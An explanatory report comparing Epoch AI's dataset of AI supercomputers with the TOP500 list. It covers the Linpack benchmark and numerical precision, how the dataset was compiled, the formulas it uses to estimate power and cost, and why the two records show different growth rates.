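# Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers compared with the TOP500 list

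## What do the TOP500 list and Epoch AI's dataset each record?

A supercomputer is a large set of processors linked closely enough to work on one problem together. Two public records track the biggest. The TOP500 list, which began in 1993, ranks 500 machines by their measured speed at solving linear equations. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on artificial intelligence, hosts the other. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a dataset of machines that contain the kind of chip developers use to train and run AI models. Many machines appear in both records, but their listed speeds can differ more than twentyfold because the records assume different numerical precision, and because TOP500 speeds are measured while Epoch AI's are calculated.

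The TOP500 list and Epoch AI's dataset both express speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. An operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop/s is 10^18.

### The TOP500 and its rules

The list started as an exercise for a small conference in Germany in June 1993, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Its compilers updated it that November to see what had changed, and a new edition has come out every June and November since. The June edition appears at a conference in Germany and the November one at a conference in the United States.

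Entry to the TOP500 list is voluntary. A machine's owner or manufacturer submits a form giving the maker, site, processors, memory and field of use, along with a benchmark result. TOP500 describes the listed machines as the most powerful systems "known to us". The list omits machines whose owners do not report them, and many companies with large AI systems do not.

The organisers' checks are light. In the call for participation for its 2026 lists, TOP500 (2026) says it will cross-check sources and contact the sites of a random sample of systems to confirm the details. The organisers also reserve the right to verify results themselves. They accept only general-purpose machines, meaning ones that can solve a range of scientific problems, and they exclude any system assembled just to get a high rank. The benchmark figures are measurements, usually made by the people who submit the machine.

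### What the benchmark measures

The benchmark, High Performance Linpack (HPL), measures how fast a machine solves a dense system of linear equations, meaning *n* equations in *n* unknowns where nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The coefficients are random. The program factors the table of coefficients into two triangular ones, swapping rows to limit rounding errors, and then finds the unknowns by substitution. Factoring takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, which is almost all the work, because the number needed for substitution grows only with *n*². The score is the number of operations divided by the time.

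Testers may choose *n*, and a larger value generally gives a better score until the problem fills the machine's memory. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests using about 80% of the memory. Solving ten million equations takes about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, or about five minutes at the speed of the machine that now leads the list.

All of those operations must use 64-bit numbers. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* also rules out a few faster methods. One is Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the usual procedure and would therefore make the computed rate meaningless. It also excludes solving the equations roughly in lower precision and then refining the answer, and imitating 64-bit arithmetic in software using whole numbers. These rules keep the method and the operation count constant so that scores from different machines are comparable.

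The computer scientist Jack Dongarra introduced the Linpack benchmark to help users estimate how long their own problems would take to run. The first results, timings on 23 computers, appeared in 1979 as an appendix to a software manual. TOP500 calls the benchmark "in some sense, an accident". Its organisers say the score reflects performance on dense linear equations and does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can". Speed depends heavily on the task. HPCG, a companion benchmark on the TOP500 site, involves less arithmetic for each number fetched from memory, and the machine that leads both rankings reaches 22 petaflop/s on it, about 1% of its Linpack speed.

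The list gives two speeds for each machine. Rmax, the measured performance, is the machine's best HPL result and determines its rank. Rpeak, the theoretical upper limit, is what TOP500 calls a "paper computation": the number of 64-bit operations the processors could complete per clock tick, multiplied by the ticks per second. LineShine, the current leader, has 13,789,440 processor cores running at 1.55 billion ticks a second, and its Rpeak of 2.736 exaflop/s implies 128 operations per core per tick. Its Rmax is 2.198 exaflop/s, or 80% of Rpeak. Real programs fall short of Rpeak for many reasons, including memory speed, the compiler and how much effort engineers put into tuning.

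The gap between measured and theoretical performance varies considerably from machine to machine. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reaches 64% of its theoretical performance, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, only 51%. El Capitan's Rpeak is 2.821 exaflop/s, slightly above LineShine's, so a list ordered by theoretical performance would put El Capitan first.

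### The list of November 2026

The 68th edition of the TOP500 list came out on 16 November 2026. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, kept the first place it had taken in June, when it became the first machine in China to lead the list since 2017. El Capitan came second with 1.809 exaflop/s, followed by Frontier and Aurora, also at American national laboratories, and Germany's JUPITER Booster. Only these five machines on the list reach one exaflop/s. The Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026) called them the only "publicly verified" exascale computers, a sensible qualification because some operators do not submit their machines.

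LineShine uses only CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary computers. The other four also use accelerators, chips that do large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Most accelerators are GPUs, which began as graphics processors and are now the usual hardware for AI.

In November, TOP500 (2026) announced that the top ten had not changed since June and that only 27 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history "by a wide margin". The highest new entry, a South Korean machine, ranked twelfth. The slowest machine on the list now runs at 2.857 petaflop/s, and all 500 together run at 19.57 exaflop/s. Both speeds come from a Russian trade press report, Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), and 翁 (2026) gives the same ones in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, for the Chinese news site Guancha. They are consistent with TOP500's own June figures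 of 2.66 petaflop/s and 18.73 exaflop/s.

The combined total grew by about 4% in six months. In the previous six months it had grown by 25%, from 14.99 exaflop/s, but LineShine alone supplied 2.2 of the 3.7 exaflop/s gained. The organisers, as Открытые системы reported, pointed to a shift away from machines built for record performance and towards AI "factories" and systems that serve many jobs and users at once. Much of that hardware never reaches the list, so the total can grow slowly even while large computers are still being built. HPL would also be a poor measure of its performance.

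### Precision and AI chips

HPL is an imperfect guide to AI performance because it uses 64-bit numbers. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits allow more precision. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven, a 16-bit number about three, and an 8-bit number little more than one. Pilz and colleagues compare the choice to writing either "$15,228,349,053.84" or "$15 billion". The short form loses detail, but it takes less space, is quicker to work with, and is good enough for many purposes.

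Training an AI model is one of those purposes. It adjusts a very large number of values, called weights, in small steps, and can tolerate a fair amount of rounding. Until the 2010s developers mostly used 32-bit numbers. In the late 2010s they moved to 16-bit numbers, at first using them only for the operations that needed the most computation and keeping higher precision where it mattered. The move to 8 bits is more recent and less complete. It required new chips and new techniques for controlling errors. Pilz and colleagues were unsure when it became common, since developers seldom report the precision they use.

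An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 GPU or Google's TPU, devotes much of its circuitry to multiplying matrices in low precision. To decide which chips counted for Epoch AI's dataset, Pilz and colleagues started with an existing catalogue of machine-learning hardware. They counted a chip outside the catalogue only if it supported 16-bit, 8-bit or similar formats, had dedicated matrix-multiplication units and very fast memory, and had already been used to train a notable AI model.

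The TOP500 was a tolerable proxy for AI performance until chips gained specialized low-precision units, because a machine's speed in one precision had been a good guide to its speed in another. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100s, and Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, are fairly close on HPL, at 561 and 442 petaflop/s. At 8-bit precision, Eagle's theoretical performance is 29 exaflop/s, nearly seven times Fugaku's 4.3.

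The TOP500's organisers know this and also publish results for another benchmark, HPL-MxP. Unlike HPL, it lets a machine do most of the work in lower precision and then recover 64-bit accuracy mathematically. In the June 2026 HPL-MxP results, El Capitan came first at 16.7 exaflop/s and LineShine fourth at 7.92. CHIE-4, which is owned by the Japanese company SoftBank and uses Nvidia B200 chips, had the biggest gain over HPL. It ranked 21st on the main list and ran 24 times faster on HPL-MxP than on HPL. But few owners have adopted the benchmark, and it doesn't affect a machine's TOP500 rank.

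### The study and its dataset

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* appeared in April 2025. It was written by Konstantin Pilz of Georgetown University, James Sanders and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, and Lennart Heim of both Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They also presented it that year in a workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The abstract of the workshop version gives more prominence to the decline of public ownership and to the possibility that academic researchers will lose access to the most capable systems.

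Pilz and colleagues compiled Epoch AI's dataset because they considered the existing data inadequate for studying AI supercomputers. Previous analyses of supercomputers had relied on the TOP500 alone, which has gaps and uses a 64-bit benchmark. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks designed for AI, depends on voluntary entries, like the TOP500. Some analysis firms kept databases of AI systems, but only for paying customers, and these described the current market rather than its history. Pilz and colleagues instead drew on company announcements, news reports and existing lists, including the TOP500. Their dataset covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each of which had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time it began operating.

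In Epoch AI's dataset, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled about every year. Companies' share of the dataset's total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, and the United States held about three quarters of the total. These figures come from a sample that covers an estimated 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer performance.

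Each entry in Epoch AI's dataset gives the number and type of chips in a system, the date it started up, its owner and its location. It also gives the system's power and cost, which are estimated where the owner hasn't published them. Unlike the TOP500, the dataset doesn't require anyone to run a benchmark. Epoch AI calculates a system's performance by multiplying the manufacturer's advertised maximum speed for the chip by the number of chips. The largest system in the study, the AI company xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips at roughly 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s each, for a total of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 200 exaflop/s. Epoch AI chose 16-bit precision as its standard because 92% of the systems in its analysis support it.

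That figure is not directly comparable with LineShine's 2.198 exaflop/s, as El Capitan's entries in both records show, so the ratio between them does not mean that Colossus is ninety times faster.

| El Capitan's performance | Precision | Measured or theoretical | Exaflop/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL result (Rmax) | 64-bit | Measured | 1.809 | TOP500 |
| Rpeak | 64-bit | Theoretical | 2.821 | TOP500 |
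| HPL-MxP result | Mixed | Measured | 16.7 | TOP500 |
| Chip speed times number of chips | 16-bit | Theoretical | about 44 | Pilz and colleagues |

The last figure is based on Epoch AI's statement that El Capitan has 22% of the performance of Colossus. It is about 24 times El Capitan's HPL result, mostly because of the difference in precision. Compared on the same basis, Colossus's theoretical performance was between four and five times El Capitan's.

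By September 2025, Epoch AI had renamed the dataset from "AI Supercomputers" to "GPU Clusters". *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the change reflects how much the data covers. Many GPU clusters do work unrelated to AI, even though the same chips could run AI models, and some lack the networking that the most demanding AI work needs. The new name is safer because a count of chips doesn't show what a machine is used for, although the dataset also includes Google's TPUs, which are not GPUs. *GPU Clusters* also says that major new clusters should generally enter the dataset within a month of their announcement. That release is dated 6 September 2025, and it is unclear whether Epoch AI has kept up that pace since.

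## How was the AI supercomputer dataset built?

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a computer system that can support training large AI models and is located on one contiguous campus. Owners rarely publish enough to show whether a machine could train a large model, so the study uses chip type and total theoretical performance, which outsiders can check more easily.

### What counts as an AI supercomputer

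Some systems were hard to classify with the chip test, which checks for hardware suited to low-precision matrix arithmetic. Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese machine with more than 100,000 processors, was borderline because its processors mainly act as CPUs. Pilz and colleagues included it because the processors support 16-bit arithmetic and the machine ranked in the top ten of its time. The test also admits some systems that fit the definition poorly. One is a Saudi cluster of 19,725 Groq chips, which Epoch AI's table of the dataset lists as only for inference, meaning that it runs finished models rather than training new ones.

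To pass the size test, a system must reach 1% of the leading system's performance, so the threshold rises as the leader grows. The researchers applied the test using each machine's highest speed in 32-, 16- or 8-bit arithmetic, although their trend analysis uses 16-bit speeds. They often express this highest speed in H100-equivalents by dividing it by the 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI warns that the unit is only a rough guide to size and is less meaningful for machines from before about 2021.

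The threshold for newly opened systems stayed below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and stood at 2,000 in March 2025, by which time xAI's Colossus had grown to 200,000 chips. For systems outside the study period, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) sets fixed minimums of 10^16 FLOP/s before 2017 and 1,000 H100-equivalents after 2024. The post-2024 minimum is half the study's March 2025 threshold, so later releases include smaller new machines than the paper did.

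Pilz and colleagues counted the chips on one campus as a single machine, after considering three other definitions. Counting only the chips in a single building would split up machines that span neighbouring buildings. A maximum distance, such as two or five miles, would require exact locations, which the researchers lacked for most systems. Setting no distance limit and counting any group of chips able to train a large model would require network details that owners almost never publish.

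Counting each campus as a separate system can understate the computing power behind a single training run, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models on chips spread over several campuses. The researchers also didn't require proof of fast networking within a campus. They thought it useful to include machines without it because an owner can upgrade the network later for roughly 10–20% of the system's total cost.

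### Finding the systems

The first entries came from Google Alerts for "AI supercomputer", which ran from June 2023 to August 2024. The researchers then divided the period from January 2019 to March 2025 into 12-day windows and ran nine searches in each, using terms such as "AI Supercomputer", "GPU Cluster" and "H100 Cluster". They took between 10 and 30 results per term, for a total of 160 per window. Short windows presumably stopped recent news from crowding out older announcements. The researchers also searched country by country for each year, using queries such as "Albania AI supercomputer". A less thorough search of 2016 to 2018 helped them work out which machines were in the top ten at the start of 2019.

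The searches found over 20,000 unique websites. A program extracted each site's text and prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to name every AI supercomputer in the text and give the number and type of its chips. After merging repeated names, the researchers had about 2,500 candidates. They used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find further sources on each, asking about its chips, completion date, location, owner and users, and whether several machines had roughly the same name.

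People then checked the candidates and added those that met the definition. An Epoch AI employee checked more than 500 important entries again, concentrating on the largest systems for their time, Chinese systems and outliers. These checks could catch a machine that GPT-4o had misread, but not one it had overlooked, unless the machine appeared in another source, such as Epoch AI's dataset of notable AI models, MLPerf results, a GPU rental marketplace or industry newsletters.

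Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. Their work was harder because Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, or give a performance figure without its numerical precision. Some combine several campuses into one total, and others count server racks. Pilz and colleagues withheld their sources and their method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or turned into malware. The public dataset omits the names of these systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit, which can shift a value by up to a third. Outsiders must ask Epoch AI for access to check these entries.

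The TOP500 was one of the dataset's sources. The researchers searched every list from June 2014 to November 2024 for machines with AI chips. A TOP500 entry usually gives the type of accelerator and the total number of accelerator cores, so they calculated the number of chips by dividing that total by the number of cores in each chip. They tested the method on machines whose chip counts they already knew.

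Germany's JUPITER shows how chip counts can be derived from the TOP500's core counts. As listed, the machine had 4,801,344 cores, of which 3,106,752 belonged to GPUs. At 132 cores per GPU, that gives 23,536 GPUs. The other 1,694,592 cores belonged to CPUs with 72 cores each, which also gives 23,536, consistent with a machine that pairs every GPU with one CPU. Nvidia's H100 also has 132 cores, so the 14,400 H100s in Microsoft's Eagle correspond to 1,900,800 accelerator cores. Epoch AI took Eagle's chip count from a press report instead of calculating it. For Tuolumne, a smaller machine at the same laboratory as El Capitan, it derived the count of 4,608 chips from the TOP500. The two records are therefore not fully independent, and where they agree on a machine's hardware, they may share a source.

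### From 825 entries to 57

The full dataset had 825 entries, many of them unsuitable for analysis. Pilz and colleagues removed them in five steps.

| Reason for removal | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the definition | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly on one site | 36 | 598 |
| Existence or details too uncertain | 15 | 583 |
| Planned, not yet operating | 113 | 470 |

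Of the first 99 entries, 85 fell below the 1% threshold, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as having chips that did not qualify. The researchers tried to mark an entry as a possible duplicate only if they thought the chance was above 25%. The study's headline figure of about 500 systems comes from the stage when 726 entries remained, 501 of them from 2019 onwards, so it is larger than the number of machines used for the results.

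Of the final 470 systems, 389 began operating in 2019 or later. The researchers calculated growth rates from only 57 of these, the ones that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit performance when they started up. They used all 470 to calculate the shares held by countries and companies. A system gets a new entry if its performance rises by more than 20% or its owner replaces most of its chips, and the old entry is no longer counted in the totals.

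The certainty filter is fairly lenient, since it keeps any system the researchers rated "likely". One of these is a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Goodyear, Arizona, which Microsoft appears to own and rent to OpenAI. Epoch AI ranks it joint first in the world on its starting date, but says that almost everything known about it comes from inference and rumour. Another is Oracle's cluster of 65,536 H200s, which ranked fourth. Oracle announced that it was available, but Epoch AI thought Oracle might only have been advertising the size of cluster it could build. Both machines are big enough to influence a trend fitted to 57 points.

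Starting dates are also approximate. The researchers generally used the date when a source first reported that a machine was running, and they expect these dates to be a few weeks to a few months late. For example, they date the 200,000-chip version of Colossus to February 2025, although some evidence suggests it was running by early December 2024.

Epoch AI has since marked the dataset as deprecated and directs users to its database of AI data centres. In November 2025 Epoch AI (2025) launched its Frontier Data Centers Hub, which tracks the construction of the largest sites through satellite images as well as public documents, so it depends less on what owners disclose.

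### Calculating performance and power

Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good test of the study's formulas because it was the largest system and xAI had published little about it beyond the chips. It had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, each with an advertised 16-bit speed of 989 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second). Multiplying that speed by the 200,000 chips gives 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The researchers ignored the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" matrices, which contain many zeros.

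The main uncertainty in this calculation is usually the chip count. Amazon described one type of cluster as having "more than 4,000" A100s, and the cloud company Vultr mentioned "thousands" of AMD chips, so the researchers had to choose a reasonable number. Even with an exact count, the calculation doesn't measure how useful the chips are. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but performs comparably on some inference tasks because its memory is fast.

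For power, the researchers used an owner's figure where they could find one, which was the case for about 15% of systems. They estimated the rest:

Power = rated power per chip × number of chips × server overhead × PUE

Server overhead covers the CPUs, network switches and storage that accompany the AI chips. The study used a factor of 2.03, taken from the specifications of Nvidia's H100 servers. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the power a data centre draws divided by the power that reaches its computers, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses. The study estimated PUE for each year by subtracting 0.29 from the American average, because specialised AI facilities were that far below the average in 2023. The estimate falls from 1.31 in 2016 to 1.10 in 2025.

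For Colossus, 700 watts × 200,000 × 2.03 × 1.10 comes to about 312 megawatts, which the paper rounds to 300. Epoch AI later lowered the overhead factor from 2.03 to 1.82, so its table now lists the same machine at 280 megawatts. Both figures are peak requirements, and average consumption is usually well below the peak.

Some of the "reported" power figures come from the TOP500, which gives a machine's average power during the benchmark. Pilz and colleagues needed peak power. They compared the two for machines where they had both, found that peak power was higher by a factor of 1.5 on average, and multiplied all the TOP500 figures by 1.5. They then multiplied by power usage effectiveness (PUE) to include the rest of the building's power use. They put PUE at 1.12 for 2024, so a machine listed at 10 megawatts that year would enter the dataset at 16.8 megawatts.

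### Calculating cost

The study's cost figures cover hardware only. Owners of public machines sometimes announce what they paid, but Epoch AI has a reported cost for just 28 of the 482 systems in a later release. For most of the others it uses this formula:

Cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The chip price is the latest one known from before the machine started up. The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of each server and is an average from three older Nvidia chips. The factor of 1.23 adds the network between servers, which earlier research estimated at 19% of the final hardware cost. The last factor is a 15% discount for buying in bulk. Together, the three factors bring the total to about 1.71 times the price of the chips.

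The estimated cost of Colossus, excluding the building, is $7.1 billion in 2025 dollars. That is $35,500 per chip, which implies a price of about $21,000 for the chip alone. A 312-megawatt data centre would cost another $3.7 billion, at the $11.7 million per megawatt that Pilz and colleagues cite from the property company Cushman & Wakefield.

The researchers think the true hardware cost is within a factor of about three of their estimate in 90% of cases. For Colossus, that is a range of roughly $2 billion to $22 billion. The estimates are uncertain because wholesale prices are mostly secret, discounts vary, and Google does not sell its TPUs, so the TPU price is also an estimate.

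Epoch AI's table gives both calculated and reported values for some machines. The calculated power figures below use the later overhead factor.

| System | Power, calculated (MW) | Power, reported (MW) | Cost, calculated | Cost, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | 143 | 150 | $3.8 billion | – |
| Frontier | 40 | 40 | $0.97 billion | $0.62 billion |
| El Capitan | 69 | 35 | $1.8 billion | $0.61 billion |
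| JUPITER | 33 | 18 | $1.1 billion | $0.29 billion |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 15 | 12 | $0.49 billion | $0.12 billion |

The power formula works well for Colossus, which uses the chip the researchers based the overhead factor on, but it gives nearly double the reported figures for El Capitan and JUPITER. Pilz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between calculated and reported power, but a formula that doubled every machine's power would correlate just as well. The reported figures are also inconsistent, because some owners include cooling and others count only the computers.

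The cost formula overestimates the cost of all four public machines in the table, by a factor of four for Alps. Outside the table, it comes closer for Japan's ABCI 3.0, giving $220 million against a reported $240 million. Some of the overestimate may reflect discounts. One trade report implied that Oak Ridge National Laboratory got nearly 50% off the GPUs for its Summit machine, and that companies had historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much as national laboratories.

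Mixing calculated and reported costs makes comparisons between companies and governments less reliable. Pilz and colleagues contrast Colossus, at $7 billion, with El Capitan, at $600 million, a ratio of about twelve. The Colossus figure comes from the formula, while the El Capitan figure comes from a public announcement. Using the formula for both would give a ratio of about four.

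## Why do AI supercomputers appear to grow faster than TOP500 machines?

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year from 2019 to early 2025, compared with 1.45× a year at the top of the TOP500. Over six years, these rates compound to a 244-fold increase for AI supercomputers and a ninefold one for the TOP500. Much of this difference arises because the researchers calculated the two rates differently. Comparing only the number-one machines over the same six years gives increases of roughly 29-fold for AI supercomputers and 11-fold for the TOP500. The remaining gap is due more to spending than to chips.

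### The study's growth rates

The 2.5× rate is the slope of a trend that Pilz and colleagues fitted to 57 machines, plotted by start-up date. They fitted similar trends to the machines' other properties.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to March 2025 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
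| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |

More chips and better chips contributed about equally, since 1.6 times 1.6 is roughly 2.5. The same split appears between Summit, the Oak Ridge machine that led in 2019, and Colossus. Summit had 27,648 Nvidia V100s and Colossus 200,000 H100s and H200s, which is 7.2 times as many chips, each 7.9 times as fast. Together that makes Colossus 57 times as fast as Summit. (A footnote in the paper gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which would make the ratio about six. The correct figure, 3.46 × 10^18, is in the paper's table of leading machines.)

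Performance per chip grew faster in AI supercomputers than in AI chips generally, where 16-bit speed improved by 1.38× a year. Pilz and colleagues think this is because the biggest machines mostly use the best chips available.

The intervals are narrow, but they reflect only the scatter of the 57 points, not the machines missing from the dataset or the choice of 2019 as the starting year. The researchers found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that lie well above the trend, but left them out of the fit because they had too little data for those years. They say that including these machines would probably lower the growth rate for chip numbers.

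### Where the TOP500 rate comes from

The comparison figure comes from a French study of supercomputers' energy use. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*, found that HPL performance on the TOP500 doubled every 1.87 years on average, which is 1.45× a year. (Another footnote in Pilz and colleagues' paper misprints this as 2.35×, although the formula beside it gives 1.45.)

Pilz and colleagues describe 1.45× as the growth of the largest TOP500 machine between 1994 and 2023. The French paper doesn't clearly state that the doubling time is for the largest machine, and its table of four-year increases suggests that the largest machine grew faster than that.

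| Increase in HPL performance | 2010–2014 | 2014–2018 | 2018–2022 | Whole period, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number-one machine | 13.20× | 4.24× | 7.68× | 1.66× |
| All 500 machines | 7.07× | 4.58× | 3.44× | 1.48× |

The last column is the twelfth root of the product of the three increases. The 1.45× rate is close to the growth of the list as a whole and well below that of its top machine. Including data back to 1994 shouldn't lower the top machine's average, because Benhari and colleagues found that growth was faster before 2013 than after. So 1.45× is probably too low a baseline for the top machine.

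Growth in TOP500 performance did slow after 2013, though. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025) found in an updated paper, *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, that performance on the list has since followed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and that owners now replace their machines less often. Only about 100 new systems a year have joined the list since 2020.

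### The same years and the same rank

A fairer comparison tracks whichever machine leads Epoch AI's dataset and whichever leads the TOP500 list over the same years. Summit is a convenient starting point because it led both in November 2018.

The top TOP500 machine's HPL score rose 7.68-fold from 2018 to November 2022, when Frontier ranked first. Frontier scored 1.194 exaflop/s in 2023, and El Capitan replaced it at the top in November 2024 with 1.742 exaflop/s, according to the reference page *El Capitan*. Multiplying 7.68 by 1.742/1.194 gives an 11-fold rise in six years, or 1.5× a year. This slightly understates the growth because Frontier's score rose between 2022 and 2023.

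| Leader | Period | Increase | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500, 64-bit measured | Nov 2018 – Nov 2022 | 7.7-fold | 1.7× |
| TOP500, 64-bit measured | Nov 2018 – Nov 2024 | 11-fold | 1.5× |
| TOP500, 64-bit measured | Nov 2018 – Nov 2026 | 14-fold | 1.4× |
| AI dataset, 16-bit theoretical | June 2019 – June 2024 | 7-fold | 1.5× |
| AI dataset, 16-bit theoretical | Nov 2018 – Nov 2024 | 29-fold | 1.75× |
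| AI dataset, 16-bit theoretical | Nov 2018 – March 2025 | 57-fold | 1.9× |

Until the middle of 2024, the performance of the leading AI supercomputer grew no faster than that of the TOP500's leader. In June 2024, the leading AI supercomputer was a Meta machine with 24,576 H100s, seven times as fast as Summit, the leader five years earlier. xAI then opened Colossus with 100,000 chips in September and doubled its size within months. Almost all of the difference in growth between the two leaders comes from Colossus, although the dataset has low coverage and may be missing larger machines from before 2024.

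The fitted rate of 2.5× is higher than any of these because it describes the top ten. Summit was already running before 2019, so it isn't one of the 57 machines, and a new machine in 2019 only had to beat the tenth-fastest to be included. The trend line therefore starts well below Summit and ends near Colossus. Part of the 2.5× growth comes from other machines catching up with a few unusually large government ones. The TOP500 shows no sign of similar catching up, since its top five and top fifteen both grew about 1.5× a year from 2018 to 2022, more slowly than its leader.

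Each way of measuring has an advantage. A trend through 57 machines depends less on any single one, while comparing only the leaders avoids having to decide which early machines to leave out. Data on training runs gives some support to the faster rate. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train the largest AI models grew 4.2× a year from 2018 to 2024. Training runs also became 1.4× longer each year, so the machines behind them must have become about 3× faster per year. The performance of the largest company-owned machines grew at a similar rate, 3.0× a year, counting each at its fastest precision. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because reports of training runs were one of the dataset's sources.

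### How much does precision matter?

Precision greatly affects how machines compare. Eagle outperforms Fugaku by a factor of only 1.3 on HPL, but by a factor of nearly 7 in theoretical 8-bit performance. The same effect appears in measured scores on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version of HPL. The figures below are from TOP500's June 2026 results.

| Machine | Main processors | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Ratio |
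|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | CPUs | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Frontier | AMD MI250X | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Aurora | Intel GPUs | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| JUPITER Booster | Nvidia GH200 | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 |
| Fugaku | CPUs | 0.442 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| LUMI (Finland) | AMD MI250X | 0.380 | 2.35 | 6.2 |
| CHIE-4 | Nvidia B200 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

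LineShine is more than twice as fast as JUPITER on HPL and level with it on HPL-MxP. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes the Chinese machine's small gain from mixed precision to its lack of low-precision accelerators. CHIE-4 is about a third as fast as LUMI on HPL but 40% faster on HPL-MxP. El Capitan's ratio of HPL-MxP to HPL speed also appears as 9.6 in some TOP500 tables, which divide by its original HPL score. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) reports that the laboratory measured the machine again for that list and got 1.809 exaflop/s.

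But a difference in precision doesn't by itself create a difference in growth. If every machine were 20 times faster at 16 bits than on HPL, both measures would grow at the same rate. Switching from measured 64-bit performance on HPL to theoretical 16-bit performance barely changes the growth rate from Summit to El Capitan. El Capitan's HPL score is at least 11 times Summit's, and its theoretical 16-bit performance is 12.6 times Summit's.

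The choice of performance measure affects the comparison between Frontier and El Capitan. El Capitan has 3.0 times Frontier's theoretical 16-bit performance but only 1.3 times its HPL score. On HPL-MxP, the ratio is 1.5, so most of the theoretical 16-bit advantage disappears even when the benchmark allows low precision. Frontier's HPL-MxP score is 79% of its theoretical 16-bit performance, while El Capitan's is 38%. Some of that difference may be due to tuning, which could still improve, but it is a reason to suspect that advertised chip speeds overstate progress between generations.

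Using measured HPL performance rather than theoretical performance can't explain much of the difference in growth rates. Among the top five machines, measured performance ranges from 51% to 82% of theoretical. Even if the leading machine's ratio had fallen from 80% to 50% over six years, measured performance would have grown only about 8% a year slower than theoretical performance.

### Energy efficiency

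Energy efficiency has improved at nearly the same rate in both datasets. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt in the leading AI supercomputers improved by 1.34× a year. From the French data, they calculated 1.31× a year for the most efficient TOP500 machines, which went from 4.5 billion HPL operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023. The definitions differ considerably. The AI figure divides theoretical 16-bit performance by the peak power of the whole data centre, while the TOP500 figure comes from benchmark runs, often on small machines. Still, if AI chips had been improving much faster than the chips in scientific machines, one would expect a bigger difference between the two rates.

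That may now be changing. The most efficient machine on the June 2026 list, KAIROS in Toulouse, reaches 73.28 billion, only 12% more than the 2023 leader. Efficiency at the largest AI sites has kept rising. The first Colossus had about 785 H100-equivalents per megawatt of power for computing equipment, using Epoch AI's revised overhead factor. Its successor, Colossus 2, has about 1,175, which is 50% more after 16 months. CHIE-4's ratio of 24 in the table above also suggests that the speed advantage of low precision is much larger on the newest Nvidia chips than on their predecessors. If so, precision will explain more of the gap in future than it did up to 2024.

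### Chips and money

Pilz and colleagues give two reasons for the faster growth of AI supercomputers. First, AI chips have improved faster than CPUs because their designers can focus on doing many matrix operations in parallel. Second, companies have rapidly increased their spending on AI supercomputers, while budgets for the government projects that shaped the TOP500 grew slowly.

The chip explanation fits the long period from 1994 better than the years since 2019. Summit, Frontier and El Capitan, which all led the TOP500, use the kind of chip that qualifies a machine for the AI dataset. Fugaku and LineShine are the exceptions among recent leaders. Accelerators are now common further down the list too. According to Открытые системы, 277 of the 500 machines had them in June 2026 and 291 in November.

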